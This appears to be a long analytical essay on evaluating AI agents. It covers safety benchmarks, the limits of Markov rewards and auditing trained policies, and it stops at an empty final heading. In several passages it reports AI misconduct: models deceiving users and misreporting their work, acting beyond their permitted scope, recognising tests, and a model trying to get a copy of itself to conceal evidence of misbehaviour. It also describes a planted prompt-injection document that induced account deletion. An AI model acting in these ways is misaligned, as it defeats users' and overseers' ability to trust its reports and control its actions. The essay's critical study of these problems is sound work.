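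Li and colleagues credit RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, with stronger safety awareness than the other models because it avoided violations in 36% of tasks, compared with 30% for GPT-5. The table doesn't really support this, because RoboBrain2.0 completed fewer tasks safely than GPT-5, and its higher safety rate comes entirely from tasks it failed without doing harm.

### Agents that do no harm because they can't act

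The phone results have the same problem on a larger scale. Agents avoided violations in 42% to 79% of tasks, but Li and colleagues call these rates artificially inflated because the agents rarely got far enough into a task to trigger a risk.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, designed a test to separate caution from incompetence. They collected 700 moments from real phone use in which the next action determines whether the outcome is safe. In one, a user has asked for a song, and the screen shows a page that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscribe button. An agent that leaves the page or taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but they put it in a third category, for agents that do nothing useful.

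AutoGLM 9B, a small model built for phones, took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and the safe action in 19.0%, and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro took the safe action in 62.0% of cases. Yet a score that counts everything except the unsafe action as harmless puts AutoGLM slightly ahead, with 90.5% to Gemini's 89.6%. A later version of AutoGLM could score worse on this measure if it became better at finding the right button.

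Some agents in the study were also almost equally competent, like policies with almost the same return. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 53.0 and 52.8 on general phone use. At the risky moments, Claude took the unsafe action in 7.9% of cases and MobileAgent in 34.8%.

An agent's inability to reach the risky part of a task can even reverse a safety ranking. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models office-style tasks, some involving malicious users or colleagues. Between 35% and 49% of the tasks failed before the agent reached anything risky, often because it couldn't navigate a website or log in. Among the tasks that did reach a risky point, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 53% and DeepSeek-R1 in 63%. But DeepSeek-R1 reached a risky point less often, so it behaved unsafely in about 32% of all tasks, against 34% for GPT-5. Vijayvargiya and colleagues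 sensibly report the rates for the tasks that reached a risky point.

### A model held back for its conduct

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

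A success rate alone would probably have favoured the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while also getting it to persist through obstacles. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not name them, so outsiders can't judge how much worse it did.

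Later releases suggest that competence and conduct can improve together. In October, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on a benchmark of professional tasks and was more likely to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations honestly.

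GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and the evidence on its conduct is less favourable. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document, according to which the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Reporting to the user was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, so OpenAI's standard evidently doesn't require a new model to match its predecessor on every measure of conduct. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model can tell tests from real use, good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

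### Competence, restraint and resistance

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, propose to report three scores for an agent instead of one. Each asks a yes-or-no question about an action:

- *Competence*: does it accomplish what the user intended?
- *Restraint*: does it use only the authority that the user granted?
- *Resistance*: is it free of control by an adversary, such as an instruction planted in a document that the agent reads?

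The usual safety score gives credit for refusing malicious requests and complying with benign ones. Suppose two agents are each asked to tidy up one folder. One uses a tool that can change only that folder, and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both get full marks for complying with a benign request, although the second exceeded its authority. A score that depends only on whether the request was benign and whether the agent refused cannot distinguish between them.

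Resistance to attacks needs its own score because training a model to refuse them can backfire. In one of Li and Zhao's examples, a document asks the agent to demonstrate account deletion "as part of QA testing" by removing a particular user. The original model refused. A version with extra training against such attacks obeyed attacks of this kind 78% of the time, because the request contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger.

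Li and Zhao claim that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the text the model reads doesn't contain the authority the user granted. They want a separate program to check each action against that authority before it happens. The check seems useful, but the claim is too strong, because some models respect the user's authority much better than others when the input does state it. Tang and colleagues gave every model the rules on what it could do without asking the user, and some models still chose the safe action far more often than others.

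The three scores also don't measure honest reporting separately. An agent could do what the user intended, stay within its authority, resist every attack, and then give a false account of how it did the work. OpenAI had two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra, and this was one of them. A false account counts against competence only if the user's intention includes getting an honest report, so a fourth score for honest reporting would be clearer.

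### Whether a penalty could restore a single score

An obvious reply is that one number is enough if it includes a penalty for bad conduct. Li and Zhao's folder example doesn't refute this, because a penalty can depend on which tool the agent used. The phone study provides the figures for a test. Take the percentage of safe actions and subtract λ times the percentage of unsafe ones, where λ says how many safe actions it takes to make up for one unsafe action:

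| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 51.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 12.7 | −11.9 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| An agent that never does anything useful | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini leads with λ = 1 and Claude with λ = 2. AutoGLM also overtakes Kimi, which chose the safe action almost twice as often. This ranking can be the right one for someone who has to pick an agent today. If an unauthorised payment is twice as bad as a correct action is good, an agent that does nothing is better than Kimi. But λ depends on the use, and an unwanted music subscription does less harm than a leaked medical record. Readers can compute the penalised score from the separate scores with their own λ, but they can't recover the separate scores from the total,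 since a total of zero could belong to AutoGLM or to an agent that never does anything useful.

The penalty can also be applied only to violations that someone notices. If a monitor catches only half of the unsafe actions, a λ of 2 works like a λ of 1, which is enough to change the order in the table. Training on the score makes this worse, because the agent can then raise its score by hiding violations as well as by avoiding them. METR mentions incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults. Even with perfect detection, there are sets of acceptable policies that no ordinary reward function can single out, with or without a penalty.

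A company could instead set a limit on bad conduct and choose the most competent agent within it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra resembles this, since better task performance did not make up for the failures in conduct. This rule requires no λ, but it requires the right measure of conduct. If the limit were 10% on unsafe actions, AutoGLM would qualify, at 9.5%, and Gemini would not, at 10.4%. If at least 80% of an agent's relevant actions had to be safe, Gemini would qualify, at 85.7%, and AutoGLM would not, at 66.7%.

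## Sets of acceptable policies that no reward function can single out

The rule "choose the most competent agent below a limit on bad conduct" is easy to state, but it is less clear whether a designer can turn such a rule into a reward for an agent to maximise. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* implies that this is always possible. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

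Abel and colleagues tested this idea for *Markov* rewards, the ordinary kind, which depend on the agent's current state and action but not on what it did earlier. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can define the task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies
- as an ordering of policies, which can mark some as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid
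- as an ordering of trajectories, which can convey an instruction such as "get to the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least to the halfway point within 20"

Naming only the best policy doesn't specify how the other policies compare. If Alice just wants Bob to reach a goal quickly, Bob can't tell whether walking into a fire is worse than staying where he is.

For each of these definitions, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the result as a limitation of one way of representing goals, so richer ways remain possible.

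### A different action in each state

The simplest example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent starts in s₀, and either action moves it to the other state. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and name the other three deterministic policies in the same way. Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state, so she accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂.

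The agent is in s₀ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in s₁ at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The return of a policy is therefore

J(πᵢⱼ) = A·r(s₀,aᵢ) + B·r(s₁,aⱼ), where A = 1/(1 − γ²) and B = γ/(1 − γ²)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Add the returns of the two acceptable policies. Between them, they take each action once in each state, so the sum is A·[r(s₀,a₁) + r(s₀,a₂)] + B·[r(s₁,a₁) + r(s₁,a₂)].
2. Add the returns of the two unacceptable policies. They also take each action once in each state, so the sum is the same, and J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁) = J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂).
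3. Suppose that some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Both sums are then 2J\*.
4. No policy can return more than J\*, so π₁₁ and π₂₂ can only add up to 2J\* if each of them returns exactly J\*. Both unacceptable policies are therefore optimal too.

The looser test, which lets acceptable policies differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one, doesn't help Alice here. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ both had higher returns than π₁₁ and π₂₂, their returns would have the larger sum, which contradicts step 2. The same addition works for two-step trajectories, so no reward can rank the two that switch actions above the two that repeat one.

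Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't help either. The general reason is that a Markov reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which of several equally good actions the agent takes in another.

The two tests give different results if Alice accepts every policy except π₂₂. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ gives π₁₁ a return of 10, π₁₂ about 5.3, π₂₁ about 4.7 and π₂₂ zero. This reward passes the looser test with ε = 5.3. No reward can pass the stricter test, because if the three acceptable policies tie, the equation in step 2 gives π₂₂ the same return. However, the reward that passes the looser test favours π₁₁, so a good learner will end up following that policy, even though Alice doesn't care which acceptable policy Bob follows.

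### Moving in one direction, and states the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" as a more natural example. On a grid, four policies do this: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward can make these four better than all the others.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why. A set of policies contains exactly the optimal policies for some reward if and only if each state can be given a list of permitted actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from the lists. If such lists exist, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, the future reward each action can lead to is the same under all optimal policies, so the actions with the highest value in each state form the lists. In the grid,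 the four wanted policies together use all four directions in every cell, so every cell's list must include all four. The lists therefore permit every deterministic policy, and a 4×4 grid with four moves in each cell has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, of them.

The difficulty arises only if the agent can reach the same cell in different ways, for example because it starts in a random cell. If it always starts in the same cell, the four straight lines from there never cross, and a penalty for leaving the line or turning back along it is enough to make a deterministic policy keep going straight. The policy could still choose turns in cells off that line, but the agent would never visit them.

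Such unvisited states produce a different kind of counterexample. Suppose a₂ keeps the agent in s₀, so that neither π₂₁ nor π₂₂ reaches s₁, and suppose Alice accepts only π₂₁. The two policies have the same occupancy, so every reward gives them the same return and none can make π₂₁ the only optimal policy. This seems much less worrying than the two-state proof, because the policies behave identically. If Alice cares what Bob would do in s₁, she can start some episodes there, so that a reward can give the two policies different returns.

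### Computing a reward, or showing that none exists

Alice doesn't have to find such proofs herself. For any finite environment and any list of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. It uses a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. For the stricter test, it works as follows:

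1. List the *fringe*, meaning all unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy of each acceptable and each fringe policy, which makes its return a weighted sum of the still unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
4. Require every fringe policy to return at least ε less than that.
5. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need some bound, since doubling them all would double ε.) If the largest ε is above zero, the rewards solve Alice's problem. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

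For the task of taking a different action in each state, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Adding the two inequalities from step 4 gives J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂) + 2ε ≤ J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁). The two sums of returns are equal, so ε can't be positive, and the procedure reports failure.

Checking only the fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved, one state at a time, until it is. Starting from an acceptable policy, these improvements can't lead out of the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be on the fringe, where returns are lower. The best policy must therefore be acceptable. This means that improving an unacceptable policy until it is optimal must at some point produce a fringe policy, just before entering the acceptable set. The original policy returns no more than that fringe policy, and therefore less than every acceptable one.

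The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of the list, but the list can be very long. In the 4×4 grid with the vase, 8 routes spare the vase and 262,144 policies follow each route, so Alice would have to list about 2.1 million acceptable policies. She also has to know the transition probabilities, and the rewards must be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding a reward that fits a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

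The procedure can also look for one reward that works in several environments, by combining their constraints. But a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately but not in both with the same reward. In one example from Abel and colleagues, an action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other, and vice versa, so the acceptable policies end up in a different state in each environment. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour each of these states over the other, which is impossible. Rewards that also depend on the action would solve this case, though Abel and colleagues suspect that others would remain.

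### How common the problem is

To see whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transitions, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and how much its policies differed.

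In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function. More sets passed the looser test than the stricter one. The clearest trend was that fewer sets were expressible as the acceptable policies became more unlike each other. To control how much the policies differed, the researchers took one policy and made others from it by giving each state's action a set chance of being replaced with a random one. They caution that the trends may not hold in other environments.

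Skalse and Abate's lists of permitted actions explain the effect. If two acceptable policies differ in two or more states, a policy that copies one of them in some states and the other elsewhere will tie with them. So a pair can pass the stricter test only if its members differ in a single state. In an environment with four states and three actions, each policy has 80 others to pair with and differs from just 8 of them in one state, so at most 10% of randomly drawn pairs can pass. The experiments show that inexpressible sets also occur outside contrived environments, but because people don't choose tasks at random, they give little indication of how often a designer would want such a set.

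When a reward does exist, it can be very effective. Abel and colleagues used a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They accepted two very cautious policies, which move at right angles to the intended direction when next to the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. With the computed reward, a standard learning method quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison favours the computed reward, because Abel and colleagues had derived it from the policies they wanted the method to find.

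### Giving the agent a memory

One reply is that the environment leaves out something that matters to the task. If Bob's state included his previous action, Alice could give him a reward of 1 for every action that differs from the last one and 0 otherwise. He would then do best by alternating actions, and since the two states also alternate, he would always take one action in s₀ and the other in s₁. In the grid, if the state included the agent's last direction, the agent could be rewarded for keeping to it.

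Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly when such a change is needed. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward can express these preferences if, and only if, they satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice:

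- *Completeness*: the person either prefers one of any two gambles or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step and serves as the discount. A common first step can therefore weaken a preference but never reverse it. Alice's preferences break this axiom because she prefers a₂ in s₁ if Bob began with a₁, and a₁ if he began with a₂.

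The case of the unreachable state is ruled out before the axioms apply, because Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with identical distributions of histories are equally good. Under these assumptions, the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that satisfy all five axioms.

Rationality doesn't seem to require the fifth axiom. Someone who wants a different lunch from yesterday's isn't irrational, but their preference violates the axiom if each day's state records only that day's menu. Adding yesterday's lunch to the state fixes this. With unlimited memory, such a fix always works for preferences that satisfy the other four axioms, because the reward for each step can be the increase in the value of the whole history so far.

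Remembering the last k actions can multiply the number of states by as much as the number of actions to the power k, and the agent has to learn what to do in each state. *Reward machines* limit this growth by storing only what the task needs. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, if it completes the steps in the right order, so the machine only has to track the agent's progress and which metal it carries. A person or a learning method still has to work out what to store.

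### Several rewards at once

Memory doesn't settle what to do when a designer cares about several things. Skalse and Abate consider an agent with several reward functions, each with its own expected return, and a rule for ranking policies by those returns. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes several natural rules, apart from degenerate cases:

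- judging each policy by the worst of its returns
- counting how many returns reach their thresholds
- maximising one return after another has reached a threshold
- comparing policies by the most important return and using the next one only to break ties

A company that sets a limit on bad conduct and then looks for the most competent agent is following the third rule. A penalty with the right weight might still make the same policy optimal. But Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of the other policies affects which one the designer gets.

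Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the rewards separate and sets a lower bound for each. A policy is acceptable if all its returns reach their bounds. For the two-state task, two rewards are enough. Action a₁ earns 0 on both, action a₂ earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second, and the bounds are 2 and −8. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows:

| Policy | First return (at least 2) | Second return (at least −8) | Within both bounds |
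|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 0 | 0 | no |
| π₁₂ | 4.7 | −4.7 | yes |
| π₂₁ | 5.3 | −5.3 | yes |
| π₂₂ | 10 | −10 | no |
| Toss a fair coin in each state | 5 | −5 | yes |

The bounds effectively require Bob to take a₂ sometimes but not always, and π₁₂ and π₂₁ are the only deterministic policies that do so. Miura proves that this approach works for every set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy as an unacceptable one.

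The last row of the table, which is not in Miura's paper, shows a limit of the method. An agent that tosses a coin at every step takes the same action twice in a row half the time, which is what Alice wanted to avoid. But its occupancy is halfway between those of π₁₂ and π₂₁. Its return under any reward is therefore halfway between theirs, so it meets every lower bound that both of them meet, and adding more rewards can't exclude it. This agrees with Miura's general condition that bounds can't separate an unacceptable policy from acceptable ones if its occupancy is an average of theirs.

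The method may also need many rewards. In the proof, it uses up to one for each unacceptable policy. For an environment with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies, that means up to 79 rewards. Miura gives no algorithm for finding these rewards.

Combining bounds with maximisation can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent may spend at most 1 on average. Option A costs 1 and earns 1, while option B costs 2 and earns 3, so only A is allowed. If each option is mixed equally with doing nothing, both mixtures are within the budget, and the one with B earns more. The agent may therefore choose an option that costs twice the limit, as long as it does nothing the other half of the time.

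Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine the fourth rule on the list, in which later rewards only break ties. This rule gives up continuity instead, since no amount of the less important reward makes up for any loss of the more important one. They find that optimal policies under this rule keep many convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies that are lost when the designer sets limits on averages. The rule suits an owner who wouldn't accept any added risk to the vase in exchange for speed. In practice, trained policies hardly ever tie exactly on the first reward, so the second would rarely matter unless the designer treated near-ties as ties.

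### Caution, and keeping options open

Expected return also ignores risk, so a sure payoff and a gamble with the same mean count as equal. In Skalse and Abate's example, many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curve, such as a logarithm, to the payoff so that each extra unit counts for less. An obvious idea is to change the reward so that its return follows the curve.

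Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns are linearly related by G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0. A curved relationship does not have this form, so no Markov reward can produce it. The proof includes trajectories that may be impossible in a given environment. In some environments, such as a tree in which each state can be reached in only one way, a suitable reward exists, but constructing it requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

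In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. The designer scores policies by their mean total reward minus a multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so once the multiple exceeds 2, the agent does better by choosing the opposite of what it received, which makes the total always 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't follow this policy, but adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

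The last group of tasks in Skalse and Abate's paper concerns what an agent *could* do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to avoid steps that would make returning impossible, even if it never actually returns. In any one environment, a designer can express this with a reward that penalises every state from which the agent can't return. No single reward expresses it in all environments, because the states to penalise depend on the layout. The designer would have to work them out for each environment, which defeats the purpose of letting an agent learn in an unfamiliar one.

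For such tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that learns its main task and also learns how well it could return to the start from each state. The agent gets less reward in states where returning is difficult. They haven't implemented it. Specialised algorithms already exist for many problems with several rewards and for some with risk, so the main drawback is that each rule needs its own method.

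These results also affect learning from human feedback, where most researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, fit a single Markov reward to people's answers. If those people are cautious about risk or judge outcomes by thresholds, no Markov reward matches their preferences, however many answers are collected.

### Aiming for a target without maximising

A designer can also give up maximisation. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which the user names several quantities and a region in which their expected totals should fall. For example, the user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. An agent that meets this target has no reason to look for a way to get more fruit or a lower price. Dima and colleagues hope this will avoid the extreme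 behaviour that can result from maximising a flawed reward.

Before each step, the agent uses a model of the environment to work out which totals it can still reach after each action. It then assigns each action a probability and a target, so that the average of these targets falls within the original region. After acting, it aims for the target that matches the action it took and the state it reached.

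Suppose the target is an expected total of exactly 10, and the action the agent prefers for other reasons can lead to at most 8. The agent then must sometimes take another action that can lead to more than 10. If that action can lead to 14, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 2/3, since 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10.

Computing every reachable total exactly would be too slow with many quantities, so the agent uses one more reference policy than there are quantities and considers only averages of these policies' totals. Planning time then grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their tests on random environments the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

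Many policies usually meet the target, and the user can add other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the totals predictable, that resemble what a trusted default policy would do, or that avoid states from which the agent could cause disorder in the environment. They advise against maximising these criteria, and propose that the agent choose actions at random, with a bias towards safer ones.

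The method requires a known, finite environment in which the agent can never return to an earlier state, though Dima and colleagues think learning could replace some of the planning. It also guarantees only averages. In the numerical example, the agent aims for 8 or 14 after its first step. Similarly, a shopper who brings home no fruit half the time and 20 pieces the other half meets a target of 10. Favouring predictable totals makes such outcomes less likely but doesn't rule them out. The method also doesn't solve Alice's problem with the two states, because any target region that contains the totals of π₁₂ and π₂₁ also contains those of the coin-tosser.

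## How many questions it takes to tell competent policies apart

When no reward function can single out the acceptable policies, an auditor can still inspect a trained policy before using it. The auditor knows that the policy scores well and wants to find out which of the many high-scoring policies it is. Shihab and colleagues worked out how many questions that takes. The number depends more on how much each question reveals than on how many candidates there are.

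### Measuring how varied the competent policies are

The auditor queries the policy one state at a time. An *exact query* returns the policy's full action probabilities in that state, and a *sample query* returns a single action drawn from them. The auditor must then output an occupancy close to the policy's own.

Closeness here means total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two occupancies over all pairs of state and action. The distance is 0 for identical occupancies and 1 for policies that never take the same action in the same state. The auditor's answer must lie within 1 − γ of the truth (0.1 if γ is 0.9) with probability at least 2/3.

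Shihab and colleagues count groups of similar competent policies. Counting individual policies would be misleading, because many do almost the same thing and there can be infinitely many if policies may randomise. N is the smallest number of groups needed to cover all competent policies, where the occupancies in each group all lie within 1 − γ of a common centre. The *capacity* is log₂ N, so it is 0 if one group covers everything and 6 if it takes 64 groups. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of groups left, so the capacity is roughly the number of questions an auditor would need if every question were perfectly chosen.

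Capacity also depends on which policies are candidates. These could be all stationary policies, or only those that a particular company's training process can produce. Shihab and colleagues state their results for a fixed class of candidates, because adding policies that nobody would deploy can raise the capacity without making the audit harder.

### 64 rooms and 3,432 routes

Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of 64 rooms, and there are 64 candidate policies. Each candidate takes an unusual action in one room, a different room for each candidate, and the usual action everywhere else. The unusual action affects neither the reward nor where the agent goes next, so all 64 policies are optimal. If the auditor asks what the policy does in one room and learns that it takes the usual action, that rules out only one candidate.

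More generally, let there be M equally likely candidates, and suppose that in any one state at most b of them depart from the usual answer. After n exact queries, the auditor's chance of naming the right policy is at most

(nb + 1)/M

The proof is short:

1. In n queries, at most nb candidates could have given an unusual answer. The chance that the deployed policy is one of them is at most nb/M, and in that case the auditor may identify it.
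2. Otherwise every answer was the usual one, and at least M − nb candidates are left that the auditor can't tell apart. This has probability (M − nb)/M, and a guess is then right with probability 1/(M − nb). Multiplying the two gives 1/M.
3. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

With 64 rooms and b = 1, 56 queries give at most an 89% chance and 57 queries give 90.6%. So the auditor has to ask about nearly every room to be 90% sure.

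On an 8×8 grid, an agent walking from one corner to the opposite one has 3,432 shortest routes, all with the same return. The auditor asks what the policy does at the start, then asks again at each cell the route reaches, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. Half of the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates 1,716 candidates. The b in the bound is therefore at least 1,716, and (nb + 1)/M exceeds 1 after two queries, so the bound no longer restricts the auditor.

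| Candidates | Number M | log₂ M | Exact queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rooms | 64 | 6 | 57, for 90% success |
| 1,024 rooms | 1,024 | 10 | 921, for 90% success |
| Routes on a 4×4 grid | 20 | 4.3 | 6, for certainty |
| Routes on an 8×8 grid | 3,432 | 11.7 | 14, for certainty |

An audit is therefore hard only if there are many candidates and each answer separates few of them from the rest. In the rooms, both conditions hold and the number of queries grows exponentially with the capacity. On the grid, the number of routes grows exponentially with the side of the grid while the number of queries grows only in proportion to it. (For the grid, Shihab and colleagues list the logarithm of the number of routes. The exact capacity would also depend on γ.)

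The room example needs a very fine tolerance to make the 64 policies count as different. Shihab and colleagues set γ at about 0.999, which requires the auditor's answer to be within 0.001 of the truth. With γ = 0.9, the tolerance would be 0.1. Any two candidates are at most 2/64, or about 0.03, apart, so they would all fall into one group and the auditor would need no questions. This is a weakness of measuring differences by occupancy, which weighs an unusual action by the time the agent spends on it. An action that takes up 1% of the agent's time can still do most of the harm.

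Auditors also rarely need to know exactly which policy they have. In the 4×4 grid with the vase, identifying a shortest route takes six questions, but two are enough to learn whether it breaks the vase, because a shortest route can only cross that cell on its second move. Needing to know less doesn't always reduce the number of questions, though, since an auditor who has to rule out unusual behaviour in every room must still ask about every room.

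A good list of candidates could save the auditor some work. If the auditor has a representative of every group, and a set of states where any two representatives act differently in at least one, asking what the deployed policy does in those states identifies its group, provided its answers exactly match those of some nearby representative. Shihab and colleagues don't claim that anyone can produce such a list efficiently, and in the room example the set would still have one state for each room.

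### When the auditor only sees actions

Assuming exact queries is optimistic, because an auditor who watches an agent sees its actions but not their probabilities. Suppose a policy takes each of two actions half of the time in each of 64 rooms, except that in one unknown room it may take one of them 52% of the time. The auditor wants to know whether such a room exists. Shihab and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of rooms and inversely proportional to the information in each sample. For small shifts from 50%, this information grows with the square of the shift, so the auditor needs on the order of 64/0.02², or 160,000, samples. If the probability in that room were 58%, the number would be on the order of 64/0.08², or 10,000.

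These figures leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of samples a real test needs. For a simple version of the arcade game Breakout, Shihab and colleagues consider an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and behaves unusually on one of 1,000 screens. The formula gives 278 samples, too few to see even a third of the screens once. Their more conservative estimate for a practical search is 9,577 samples.

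### Staying close to a trusted policy

Someone who controls the training can make the audit easier by leaving fewer possibilities open. Discouraging randomness isn't enough, because two different deterministic policies are both free of it. Shihab and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for distance from a trusted reference policy π₀:

penalised score of π = J(π) − λ · distance between the occupancies of π and π₀

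J is scaled to equal the occupancy-weighted average reward. If the reference is optimal, it has the highest possible penalised score, J\*, since its distance from itself is zero. Any policy that scores within α of J\* must have an occupancy within α/λ of the reference's, because at a larger distance the penalty would exceed α, and no policy's J exceeds J\*. Once λ is at least α/(1 − γ), all these policies fit into one group and the capacity is zero.

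A test of this lists all 252 shortest routes on a 6×6 grid, with α = 0.01 and a reference that goes right five times and then down five times. The distance here is the share of the ten moves on which a route differs from the reference.

| Penalty λ | Largest distance allowed | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

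With λ = 0.05, the only other route left is the one that cuts the corner by going down one move early.

The penalty preserves whatever the reference does, good or bad. If the reference route breaks a vase, the only route left at λ = 0.10 breaks it too. The audit becomes easy because someone has already approved the reference, which Shihab and colleagues say must itself be trusted. Their proof also requires the reference to be optimal, and anyone who has a trusted, optimal policy could deploy it directly.

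A penalty of this kind is more useful when the reference policy is decent but leaves room for improvement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study that case in *Correlated Proxies*, where the reference in the traffic simulator, for example, imitates ordinary human driving. The designer's reward is only a proxy for what people want, but it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximising the proxy minus a penalty on occupancy distance guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. Their distance grows especially large when a policy enters states the reference rarely visits, where nobody knows whether the proxy still works.

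Laidlaw and colleagues compared the occupancy penalty with the usual penalty on differences in action probabilities. The occupancy penalty led to higher true reward in four environments, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation. One plausible reason is that a single wrong turn barely changes an agent's action probabilities but can change every state it visits afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the distance between occupancies with a neural network, so the method doesn't require a list of all states. It still depends on the choice of reference policy, because a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under careful driving may not do so under reckless driving.

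### Testing a policy against a person's own reward

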